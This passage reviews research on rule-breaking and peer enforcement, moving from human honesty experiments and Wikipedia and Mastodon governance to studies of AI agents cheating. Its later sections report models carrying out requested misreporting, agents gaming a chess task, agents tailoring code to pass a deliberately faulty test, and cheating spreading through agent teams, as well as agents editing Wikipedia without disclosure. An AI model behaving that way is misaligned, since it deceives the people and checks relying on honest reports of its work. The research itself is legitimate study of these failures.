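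Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that people break rules more often after seeing others break them. These results seem to conflict with Abeler and colleagues' test, in which changing people's expectations of others had no effect. This may be because participants in that test only imagined how others might report, whereas the traffic-light participants watched others break the rule. Ignoring a red light may also feel less serious than lying.

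In several studies that Dato and colleagues review, researchers told participants how common lying really was. Participants who had thought lying was rarer then lied more, and those who had thought it was more common lied less. Publishing accurate figures could therefore reduce lying in a community whose members overestimate it, but would increase lying in one whose members underestimate it. A golf club that publicises its few cheats without saying how many members are honest might make cheating more common.

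### Honesty pledges

A simple way to encourage honesty is to ask for a promise, and for years popular advice was to have people sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The advice came from a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, which reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in the form. In 2020 the same researchers, with other colleagues, reported that they could not replicate the effect. In 2021 other researchers presented evidence that somebody had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment, which concerned the mileage that drivers reported to a car insurer. The journal then retracted the paper.

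The failed replication and the retraction leave little reason to think that the position of a signature affects honesty, but a promise could still make people more honest. In a very large study published in 2025, Zickfeld and colleagues tested oaths that people took before they had a chance to be dishonest, and concluded that the effect depends on what the oath says.

An oath also reminds people of the rule, and most people in the traffic-light study waited just because the instructions told them to. An experiment that compares an oath with no oath therefore can't separate the effect of the promise from that of the reminder. A tennis club would benefit from knowing whether players who promise to call lines fairly are more honest than players who have only read the line-call rule.

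### Letting a machine make the report

In all these experiments, people who wanted to cheat had to do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let them hand the job to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some made the reports themselves, and others gave instructions to a machine in one of three ways:

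| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine, either honest or dishonest | about 50% |
| They set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | about 15% |

The figures come from two experiments with very similar results, one in which people had to use the machine and one in which they could choose whether to use it. The drop from 95% to 15% might partly reflect the dial, which had five settings between the two ends and so offered many ways to be slightly dishonest. However, the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported and when they changed the labels on the dial.

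Köbis and colleagues argue that people find cheating easier when they don't have to give explicit instructions for it. Someone who programs a machine to report a six after rolling a one has to specify the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This fits the evidence that people care about seeing themselves as honest. It also means that someone strongly averse to lying can still deploy a dishonest agent if the instructions are vague enough.

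The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language, for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of recipient. The models were more likely than people to obey requests to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second task, declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60%. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

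When a dishonest person delegates to another person, the other's conscience may therefore stop the cheating, but these models were much less of a check. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. The comparison also covers only cheating that somebody asked for, so it doesn't show whether a model would cheat or copy a cheating team-mate without being asked.

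Adding a warning to the instructions usually reduced obedience. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls was more effective than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. This is awkward because somebody has to anticipate each kind of cheating and attach the ban to a request from the person who wants to cheat.

In both tasks, 74% of the people who had given instructions said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had asked for cheating. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest always giving people the option to report for themselves, perhaps as the default. That may work for a tax return, but it is unlikely to work for an agent that makes thousands of reports a day.

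## Field evidence from online communities

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, along with the account or IP address that saved it. Editors therefore rarely need to argue about who did what, unlike curlers and basketball players, who argue about contact that left no trace. Most disputes between editors are about whether an edit was acceptable, and some are about who is behind an account.

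### From revert to sanction on Wikipedia

When a Wikipedia editor adds a claim to an article and another editor reverts (undoes) it, the first editor should make their case on the article's talk page. If the two keep undoing each other's work, they are in an edit war, and both can be penalized even if one of them is right. Wikipedia's edit warring policy also includes the three-revert rule, which bars anyone from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. The limit applies to each person, not each account, and a fourth revert just after the 24 hours usually counts too. Undoing obvious vandalism is exempt.

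Wikipedia's three-revert rule, introduced in 2004, bars an editor from reverting a page more than three times in 24 hours. Editors who disagree about whether a sentence is biased can still count each other's reverts, which avoids some arguments over whether someone broke the rule. The rule reportedly cut reverts by half.

No software detects breaches, so somebody has to report them. Editors who break the rule by mistake should undo their own latest revert, and administrators may then decide not to block them. Otherwise, a first breach usually brings a 24-hour block. In the reporting inequality, r is therefore very small, and p is high because the other editor is watching the same page, so even a selfish editor has a good reason to admit the breach.

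If the talk page doesn't settle a dispute about the content of a Wikipedia article, the editors can ask for a third opinion, post on a noticeboard for the relevant policy, or open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to weigh in. Nearly all of these require evidence that the editors tried to discuss the dispute first. Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy has a separate route for misconduct. A complaint starts on the accused editor's own talk page and can then go to an administrators' noticeboard. Arbitration is the last resort, and the arbitrators don't rule on what an article should say. Administrators look at the complainant's behaviour as well as the accused's, which probably discourages false reports.

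The system's record is hard to judge. By mid-2020, editors had taken 2,520 disputes to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where volunteers help them look for a compromise. Of these, 237 ended in success, 149 ended in failure, and the other 85% closed without a result. Many of those editors had skipped the earlier steps, so the 61% success rate among cases with a clear outcome may be a fairer measure. In a study of 5,414 editor profiles, the editors who won edit wars cited policies more often and were more likely to ban their opponents. They may have won because they were right more often, or just because they were better at using the procedures.

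Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators' blocks are meant to prevent damage, not to punish. Administrators shouldn't normally use their powers in disputes they are part of. As a backstop, the arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation can ban editors under Wikipedia's banning policy.

### Paid editing as a self-report

Wikipedia's records don't show whether somebody paid for an edit. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use to forbid undisclosed paid editing, according to The Signpost (2014), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline requires paid editors to name their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. The rule relies on self-reporting because often only the editor and the client know about the payment.

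The incentives discourage disclosure. Paid editors who disclose attract scrutiny, and under the guideline they are encouraged to request changes on the talk page, where others decide. The client loses control of the wording, which is what it was paying for. An editor who doesn't disclose risks a block, but can open a new account for free.

Editors detect some breaches by noticing accounts that behave alike. In 2013 one such investigation led to blocks or bans for more than 250 accounts connected with Wiki-PR, a firm that sold editing services, and the disclosure rule followed. Former employees said a second firm started by Wiki-PR's founders kept editing for clients anyway. In 2015 editors uncovered 381 accounts belonging to a ring that extorted money from businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected.

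Others come to light because insiders talk. *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, published in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter Uncovered, quotes a former PR employee saying the question was how to keep going "without getting caught". The Bureau's 2026 investigation of Portland Communications alleged that others had edited Wikipedia on the firm's behalf between 2016 and 2024, with many of the edits made through an outside consultant, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. Portland said that it has no relationship with the consultant's firm and that its policy is to strictly follow all platforms' guidelines.

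If the allegations are right, nobody publicly exposed the earliest edits for about ten years. A firm that gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before would treat a penalty ten years away as if it were 35% of its size.

Nobody knows what share of paid editors comply, because accounts that don't disclose are visible only once somebody catches them. The known cases probably overstate the role of large networks, since investigators can find a pattern across hundreds of accounts but not in a freelancer's single account. Even perfect detection wouldn't lead to uniform enforcement. The Signpost expected the Foundation to enforce the rule selectively, because the rule's wording was broad enough to cover well-meaning editors.

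### Posting the rules on Reddit

Some people break rules because they don't know them. In 2019 J. Nathan Matias published a randomised trial of a remedy in Reddit's science forum, which had over 13 million subscribers. Volunteer moderators there remove comments that break the forum's rules. Matias's software posted a notice of the rules at the top of a randomly chosen subset of the trial's 2,190 discussions.

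The notice stating the rules raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points, measured by whether moderators left their comments up. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average.

Together, these two results can mean more work for moderators. Suppose that without the notice, newcomers would post 100 comments and 30 would break the rules. With the notice, they post 170, of which 22%, or about 37, break the rules. By this rough calculation, the notice increases the number of breaches whenever more than about 19% of newcomers' comments would break the rules without it.

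The trial is stronger evidence about cause and effect than anything from sport, because the notice was assigned to discussions at random. But moderators could see the notice too, and it may have affected what they removed. A notice also reminds people that somebody is enforcing the rules, so the trial can't separate the effect of learning a norm from the fear of losing a comment. The forum is also heavily policed, and the site's owner can close any community. The result is weak evidence about people who know a rule and have a reason to break it, such as paid editors.

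### Cutting links between servers

Mastodon is a social network made up of many independent servers that pass messages to each other. Each server's administrator enforces the rules for the accounts on it, but nobody has authority over the whole network. An administrator can't remove an abusive account on another server, but can complain to that server's administrator, put up with the abuse, filter the server's messages or cut the link completely, which is called defederation.

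Defederation, in which one server blocks another, punishes a whole group for what some of its members did. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, examined 214 cases on Mastodon and similar servers. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, all of which had previously replied to someone on the other side. They compared each account with a similar one unaffected by any block, over the 13 weeks before and after the block.

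A typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after, while its counterpart posted 22.8. Accounts on the blocking servers lost no more activity than their counterparts did. Blocking therefore seems to do very little harm to the servers that impose it, which helps when nobody wants to be the one who punishes.

But when Colglazier and colleagues used software to estimate how likely posts were to be toxic, they found no detectable change after a block on either the blocked or the blocking servers. This is unsurprising, because users often receive no notice of a block or the reason for it. Most of the accounts studied may also have done nothing wrong, since the researchers selected them because they had replied to users on the other server, not because they had been abusive. A block can still protect the blocking server's users even if nobody's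 behavior improves, because they no longer see the other server's posts.

The study left out accounts that went through blocks on more than one day, so it offers little evidence about notorious servers that many others cut off. It also did not measure whether administrators of blocked servers became stricter with their own users, the most likely way for a group sanction to improve behaviour. A similar sanction might suit AI agents, because blocking everything from one operator would cover new copies of its agents as well as old ones. The operator could still set up a new server, though, since servers can join the network without anyone's permission.

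### Staking money on a claim

Kleros, a dispute service that runs on a blockchain, hosts lists that anyone can add to. A person who submits an entry puts down a deposit as a guarantee that it meets the list's rules. For a limited time, anyone else can challenge the entry by also putting down a deposit. If nobody does, the entry goes on the list. Otherwise, a randomly drawn jury votes, and the winner gets the loser's deposit, minus fees.

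Jurors also stake money, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be drawn. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for trade between AI agents, point out that splitting a stake among many identities therefore gains nothing. This solves the problem of easily created identities, but gives more power to people with more money. There is no referee, but someone who bought enough of the stake could act as one. Jurors lose money for voting with the minority, so, as in peer prediction, they may vote for whatever they expect the others to choose.

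An entry that nobody checks counts as true, and people may have no reason to check. Suppose the deposit is 100, checking an entry costs 2, and a false entry that survives is worth 25 to its submitter. Ignoring fees, checking is worthwhile only if more than 2% of entries are false. If nearly everyone is honest, checkers lose money and stop. But lying is profitable whenever fewer than 20% of entries get checked, so false entries then become more common until checking is profitable again. The system probably settles with about 2% of entries false and about 20% checked.

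The system can't eliminate false entries this way, because its checkers earn their money by finding them. A deposit of 1,000 would cut the share of false entries to about 0.2%, but it would also shut out honest people who can't raise the money. The organisers could also plant false entries and pay whoever finds them, so that checking stays worthwhile even when everyone else is honest.

A long run without challenges can also mean either that the entries were sound or that nobody checked them. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for agents that buy and sell services, and none fully guaranteed that only satisfactory work would pass. Seven offered a limited guarantee or one that depended on further conditions. When work is expensive to check and worth little, the unmet condition may well be that someone is willing to challenge it.

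### Do agents on Moltbook correct each other?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with communities, comments and votes. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified 175,036 agents in Moltbook's first two months, and the site reported over 14 million comments.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for signs of peer enforcement in an early sample of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as containing instructions if it used words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of the posts did. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain a warning, such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Insults were rare. Manik and Wang conclude that agents challenge risky instructions without anyone in charge telling them to.

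The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Giving an instruction doesn't in itself break a rule, and a post containing the word "should" may be harmless. Keyword matching also can't separate rebukes from agreement. If an agent explains how to avoid a risky program and another replies that the program is indeed risky, the method counts the reply as norm enforcement. Approving replies outnumbered warnings overall, and there was only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts can't have received a reply. The study also doesn't show whether any agent followed an instruction or heeded a warning.

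Manik and Wang also treat every account as autonomous, which nobody can verify. The platform doesn't check whether a person is running an account by hand, so *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* could not determine which accounts were. Even a real agent follows files where its owner sets its beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), so a cautious reply may reflect an owner who asked for caution. Some owners also got past the site's checks to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents.

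*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate accounts that ran by themselves from those where a person intervened. The most dramatic material, including manifestos against humanity and claims of consciousness, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting. The warnings that Manik and Wang counted may have a different origin, but nobody has applied this timing analysis to them.

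Agents that did seem to run by themselves hardly formed relationships. If one commented on another's post, the other almost never returned the comment, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human networks. About 86% of first contacts came from an agent seeing a new post in its feed. These agents resemble the theorists' strangers who rarely meet again, so they would need a shared reputation to keep each other honest. Moltbook has vote totals and follower counts, but these measure popularity rather than honesty.

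Moltbook is also subject to some central control, because whoever can reset the agents' access credentials can exclude an agent. After a security breach forced the site offline at the end of January, such a reset cut accounts off until they logged in again.

### AI agents as Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it. In early March 2026, editors noticed an account called TomWikiAssist that had written several articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account had stated on its user page, without being asked, that an AI agent was operating it. When an editor questioned it, it immediately confirmed that it was an AI, ForkLog reports. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked it for running without approval.

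The agent had disclosed that it was an AI but had not asked for permission. Gizmodo reported that it later accepted on its blog that the block was fair, but complained about how editors had treated it. Its owner may have influenced those posts, so they are weak evidence of how an agent responds to a sanction.

An editor who admits a fourth revert and undoes it may avoid a block, but this agent's disclosure made it easier to block. Wikipedia had good reason to stop an unapproved bot, but an owner who wants an agent to keep editing could conclude that it should not disclose that it is a bot. One of the editors involved told ForkLog that they had been lucky with this bot, because others have an interest in hiding what they are.

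Wikipedia has since tightened its rules. Its earlier guideline only stopped people from using AI to generate whole new articles. The new one, proposed by Lebleu, lets editors use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing only if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own (Reporters' Lab, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales also opposes letting AI edit articles directly because he thinks its fabrications are still a serious problem (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). An agent that tries to write articles therefore has little to gain from disclosing that it is an AI.

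In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Nobody had disclosed these agents or sought approval for them. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see. Some edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate with each other.

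The Foundation looked for these edits only after reports of agents misusing other websites, and it was concerned by how much work it took to find them. Volunteers are good at catching bad changes to articles that many of them watch, but they may miss test edits in obscure places. As with paid editors, nobody knows how many agents edit without disclosing it.

The Foundation wants AI companies to run their agents so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how the agents interact with their sites. This would make developers responsible for disclosure instead of leaving it to each agent or its user.

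## Experiments on cheating by AI agents, alone and in teams

Wikipedia's editors can count only the undisclosed agents they catch. Researchers running an experiment have a log of everything each agent did, so they can also count agents whose cheating would otherwise go undetected. Some of the earlier experiments used chess.

### Chess against a stronger opponent

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told AI agents to win against a chess engine. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, often cheated without any encouragement. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adapted the test and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions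 forbade it. Small changes in the prompt's wording changed the results considerably, so a cheating rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

Goodhart Labs built a newer version in which the agent plays against the chess engine Stockfish. The instructions say that the test measures the agent's own chess ability and that only a win scores. The agent can find a service on its machine that uses Stockfish to recommend moves. According to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (September 2026), Goodhart Labs reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this service in 18 of 20 games.

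The instructions never forbid using the engine, so it is debatable how much of this is cheating. In echohive's own runs of the test, one agent announced that it would consult the service, then did so 63 times and won. Its openness may mean that it didn't think it was breaking a rule.

### An honesty agreement before the game

echohive played 20 games with GPT-6 Astra. Ten agents received only the task, and the other ten first read a 95-word agreement. It addressed the model as an equal, offered it honesty and asked for honesty in return, and let it decline to take part. It didn't mention chess engines. Three of the ten agents without the agreement used the engine, and none of the ten with it did. Those ten all played to the end and lost.

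Chance could easily explain this difference. If the agreement had no effect and three of the 20 agents would have used the engine anyway, the probability that all three were in the group without the agreement is (10 × 9 × 8)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 10.5%. It is equally likely that all three were in the other group, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.21. With the same percentages from 20 games per group, p would have been about 0.02.

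echohive also ran the games in batches, one after the other, so anything else that changed between batches could have affected the result. Another problem is that no group read a neutral text of similar length, or a plain reminder to be honest. As with the pledges that people sign, we can't tell whether a promise would do more than a reminder. The difference between the two sets of games without an agreement (30% cheating in echohive's and 90% in Goodhart Labs') also shows how much the rate can depend on the software that runs the agent and on its settings.

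### A test that correct code fails

The chess agents could win only by using the engine or by playing beyond their ability. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents an honest alternative to cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or tailoring the code to them. An agent could cheat to pass the faulty test, submit correct code that failed it, or write "ABORT" and report the fault.

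Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. This total counts some agents once per round, so there were at most about 12,400 separate agents. The first 14 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams of four or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and 4 of 68 agents cheated when Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

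The sentence was true, and the ban on cheating still applied. An agent could have read the sentence as a hint that nobody would look beyond the tests, which means a low chance of detection in the reporting inequality. It could also have read the sentence as a statement of what the people in charge really wanted.

From the second round, team members could read a shared file containing each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

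This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems are presumably more tempting to cheat on than others. If nobody in a team cheated in the first round, the problem itself may have been the reason. Later experiments avoided this by planting the record and using the same problems in every condition. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, up from 44%. The older gpt-4.1 went up to 86%, having cheated only 9% of the time without the cheat in the record, while gpt-5.6-terra reached 58%, compared with 17% before.

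Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. With an accepted cheat in the record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Permission, or a method to copy?

An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that the team tolerates cheating. It also gives the agent working code for getting past a test that no correct program can pass. Vaid tried to separate these effects by editing the text around the cheat and leaving the cheat unchanged. The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna cheated before and after each edit.

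| Edit to a record with an accepted cheat | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the author | 96% → 68% |
| Remove the sentence about how the system accepts code | 96% → 81% |
| Remove the labels | 96% → 88% |
| Add a note admitting that the test is faulty | 95% → 81% |
| Add an honest agent's note explaining why it gave up | 96% → 93% |

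The odds of copying were about 22 times higher when the record labelled the cheat accepted than when the cheat had no label, a rejection or a reversed acceptance. Most of these edits should have made little difference if agents were only copying a method. The acceptance sentence is even better evidence that permission matters, because the single agents who read it had no cheat to copy. Some agents also gave acceptance as their reason, including one that wrote "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

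But permission can't explain everything, because two-thirds of agents still cheated after reading that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling agents that the same code came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no further difference. The code may have been unconvincing, since in a later experiment agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written.

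The design can't fully separate the two explanations because "accepted" also means that the code passed the tests. Agents therefore learn from "accepted" that the method works, and may infer from "rejected" that it doesn't. Agents could run the tests themselves, which reduces the problem. The line about the audit avoids it, since the cheat had clearly passed, but also mentions a penalty, so agents may have cheated less to avoid being penalised. A cleaner test would be to tell agents that the cheat had passed and that the project lead disapproved, without mentioning any consequences.

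Vaid also tested whether a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, internally represented cheating as permitted. The test used a probe, a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it is representing a particular idea. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating is allowed), the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference fits the permission explanation, but the confidence intervals overlap.

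### Rejections and warnings

In most of the experiments, the system accepted any code that passed the tests. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code before deciding. It approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well.

The reviewer detected nearly every cheat, which most theories of enforcement treat as the difficult part, but about a third of the next agents still cheated. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help, but Vaid didn't test this. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, which would prevent the most harmful label from appearing.

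Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating substantially if they came early enough. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A team chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced this to 18 of 84. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. In another experiment, with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

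Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An agent that sees a teammate cheat should therefore report it before anyone accepts the work. Where the report appears also matters, because the honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect.

Vaid arranged for these warnings to appear, so the experiments show what effect a peer report can have, but not how often agents would send one without being told to.

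### New problems and large networks

Cheating carried over to new problems as long as the conversation continued. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on the next, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%, which could easily be due to chance. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of the bad influence, but it also removes what an honest agent has learned about its teammates.

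Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

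Most of the first 11% must have started cheating for some reason other than copying the planted cheater. It had only six neighbours, and even if all six copied it, they would make up about 3% of the agents that weren't planted. A separate experiment suggests that the others started cheating because they saw honest code fail. When six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

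The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. About a third of the network data came from a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one programming problem and one model.

### What one teammate's message changes

An agent in Vaid's teams could read a teammate's solution to the same problem. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ruled out this kind of copying by giving each teammate a different problem. They wanted to test a theory from criminology that people learn from others both how to break rules and how to justify breaking them. The theory is hard to test on people because those inclined to break rules may choose friends like themselves, but the researchers could assign AI agents to their companions at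 random.

The preregistered experiment had 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth that followed a script. Each problem again had one test that correct code would fail. After the three agents had run their tests once, the scripted agent either announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", announced that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent. Half of the teams were told that a human auditor would review the chat.

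| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The cheating teammate roughly doubled the odds of cheating (odds ratio 1.96) and the honest one cut them by about two-thirds (0.35), after adjusting for the model and the problem. Both effects were statistically significant, but they depended heavily on DeepSeek. The honest message prevented 30 cheats among 420 agents, 20 of them by DeepSeek agents. The cheating message added a net 14 cheats. DeepSeek agents cheated 12 more times and Qwen agents seven more, while Kimi and Gemini agents cheated slightly less than they had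 with a silent teammate.

Timing explains some of the differences between models, because a teammate can't influence a decision that an agent has already made. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written code that passed the faulty test before the scripted agent said anything, and it never read the message. The same was true of 68% of Kimi agents' code, but of only 20% of DeepSeek and Qwen agents' code.

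The message also changed how agents justified cheating. Among those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after hearing from the cheating teammate, compared with 3.4% after hearing nothing. Several called it the team's norm or established practice, although they had heard from only one teammate. The coders often disagreed about which statements counted, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, a human coder who didn't know which group each agent was in found a similar difference in a sample.

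The prospect of an audit unexpectedly made agents more likely to discuss their tasks, which their instructions forbade. Of those that expected an audit, 6.3% did so, compared with 3.2% of the others. Most of the messages from agents expecting an audit pointed out the faulty test, so they may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to.

Both Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports. No other model did so in more than 20%. Only two agents in the experiment confronted the cheating teammate directly. In a team without a central enforcer, there might be nobody to receive reports like those made to the user.

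### Where the two studies agree

Vaid, and Ozer and colleagues, found that a teammate's conduct can change an agent's behaviour when that behaviour isn't already fixed. In both studies, agents that cheated often referred to what the team accepted, and honest messages in the chat reduced cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules throughout. The traffic-light experiments found that people also break rules more often after watching others break them.

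A cheating teammate had a much smaller effect in Ozer and colleagues' study, probably partly because of the instructions. The researchers told every agent that its task would be accepted when all the tests passed, which is very close to the sentence that made Vaid's agents cheat. They also told each agent that this was its fourth attempt and that the team lead had criticised the first three. They forbade editing the test file but, unlike Vaid, didn't forbid tailoring the code to the test. As a result, 63% of agents cheated even with a silent teammate, and some of them may not have thought they were breaking a rule.

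The studies also differ on whether cheating spreads between unscripted agents. Vaid found that it does, in teams whose code automatically appears in a shared record. Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does, but only 60 of their 1,260 agents posted anything in the chat. DeepSeek agents that read a post from another unscripted agent cheated 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those that read no such post, but this comparison is based on just 71 agents. Cheating may spread mainly when the system publishes agents' work for them.

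### When the first cheat comes from training

Vaid's planted cheats came mostly from ordinary models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to cheat on coding tasks. They then gave 14 other models examples of code from these two models. The examples came from different tasks, so the other models couldn't simply reuse a solution.

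Claude Opus 4.7 copied one of the two cheating strategies in 52% of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85% after seeing ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied it less than 1% of the time. These results appear to be the opposite of Vaid's, in which the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

The results differ partly because the studies tested different model versions. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, copied the same strategy only 15% to 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 also had only one attempt. When Hu and colleagues let models revise code that had failed, GPT-5.5 cheated in about 4% to 30% of those cases, depending on the examples. Vaid's agents could also see correct code fail before they submitted anything. GPT-5.5 may therefore avoid cheating until honest work has failed.

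Most of the open models copied almost nothing, but some may have been unable to make the cheat work, so a low rate of copying isn't always a sign of honesty. Inability can't explain Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments, because the model found the fault and reported it every time. The appearance of the cheat matters too. Opus 4.7 copied the strategy that looked like ordinary testing code far more often than the other, which had no obvious purpose in a solution. It copied that second strategy in 15% to 19% of submissions.

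Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should spread after the original cheat has left. Suppose a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats, and each new agent sees k of them. It has a probability of about kx of seeing a cheat. Let θ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and u the probability that an agent passes honestly when it has seen no cheats. Each attempt produces about kxθ cheats and u honest passes, so the share of cheats in the next round is roughly

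x × kθ/u

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1, where u is the probability that an agent can solve the problem honestly. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, the ratio is 1.25, so a 4% share of cheaters grows to 5%. If agents can solve the problem honestly 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.625 and cheating declines. Cheating therefore spreads more easily on harder tasks, even among equally honest agents. In chains of agents working on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's use of one strategy grew after the original cheater had gone, and its code comments contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for cheating.

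The formula assumes that agents never start cheating by themselves. Many of Vaid's agents did, and in that case cheating would persist at some level even with a ratio below 1.

Cheats can also gain influence without anyone copying them. Hu and colleagues asked models acting as managers to assign each task to one of four coding agents, based partly on how often each agent's past work had passed. Several managers chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. Agents that report honest failures therefore get less work, which is an automated form of the selection problem that worried the theorists.

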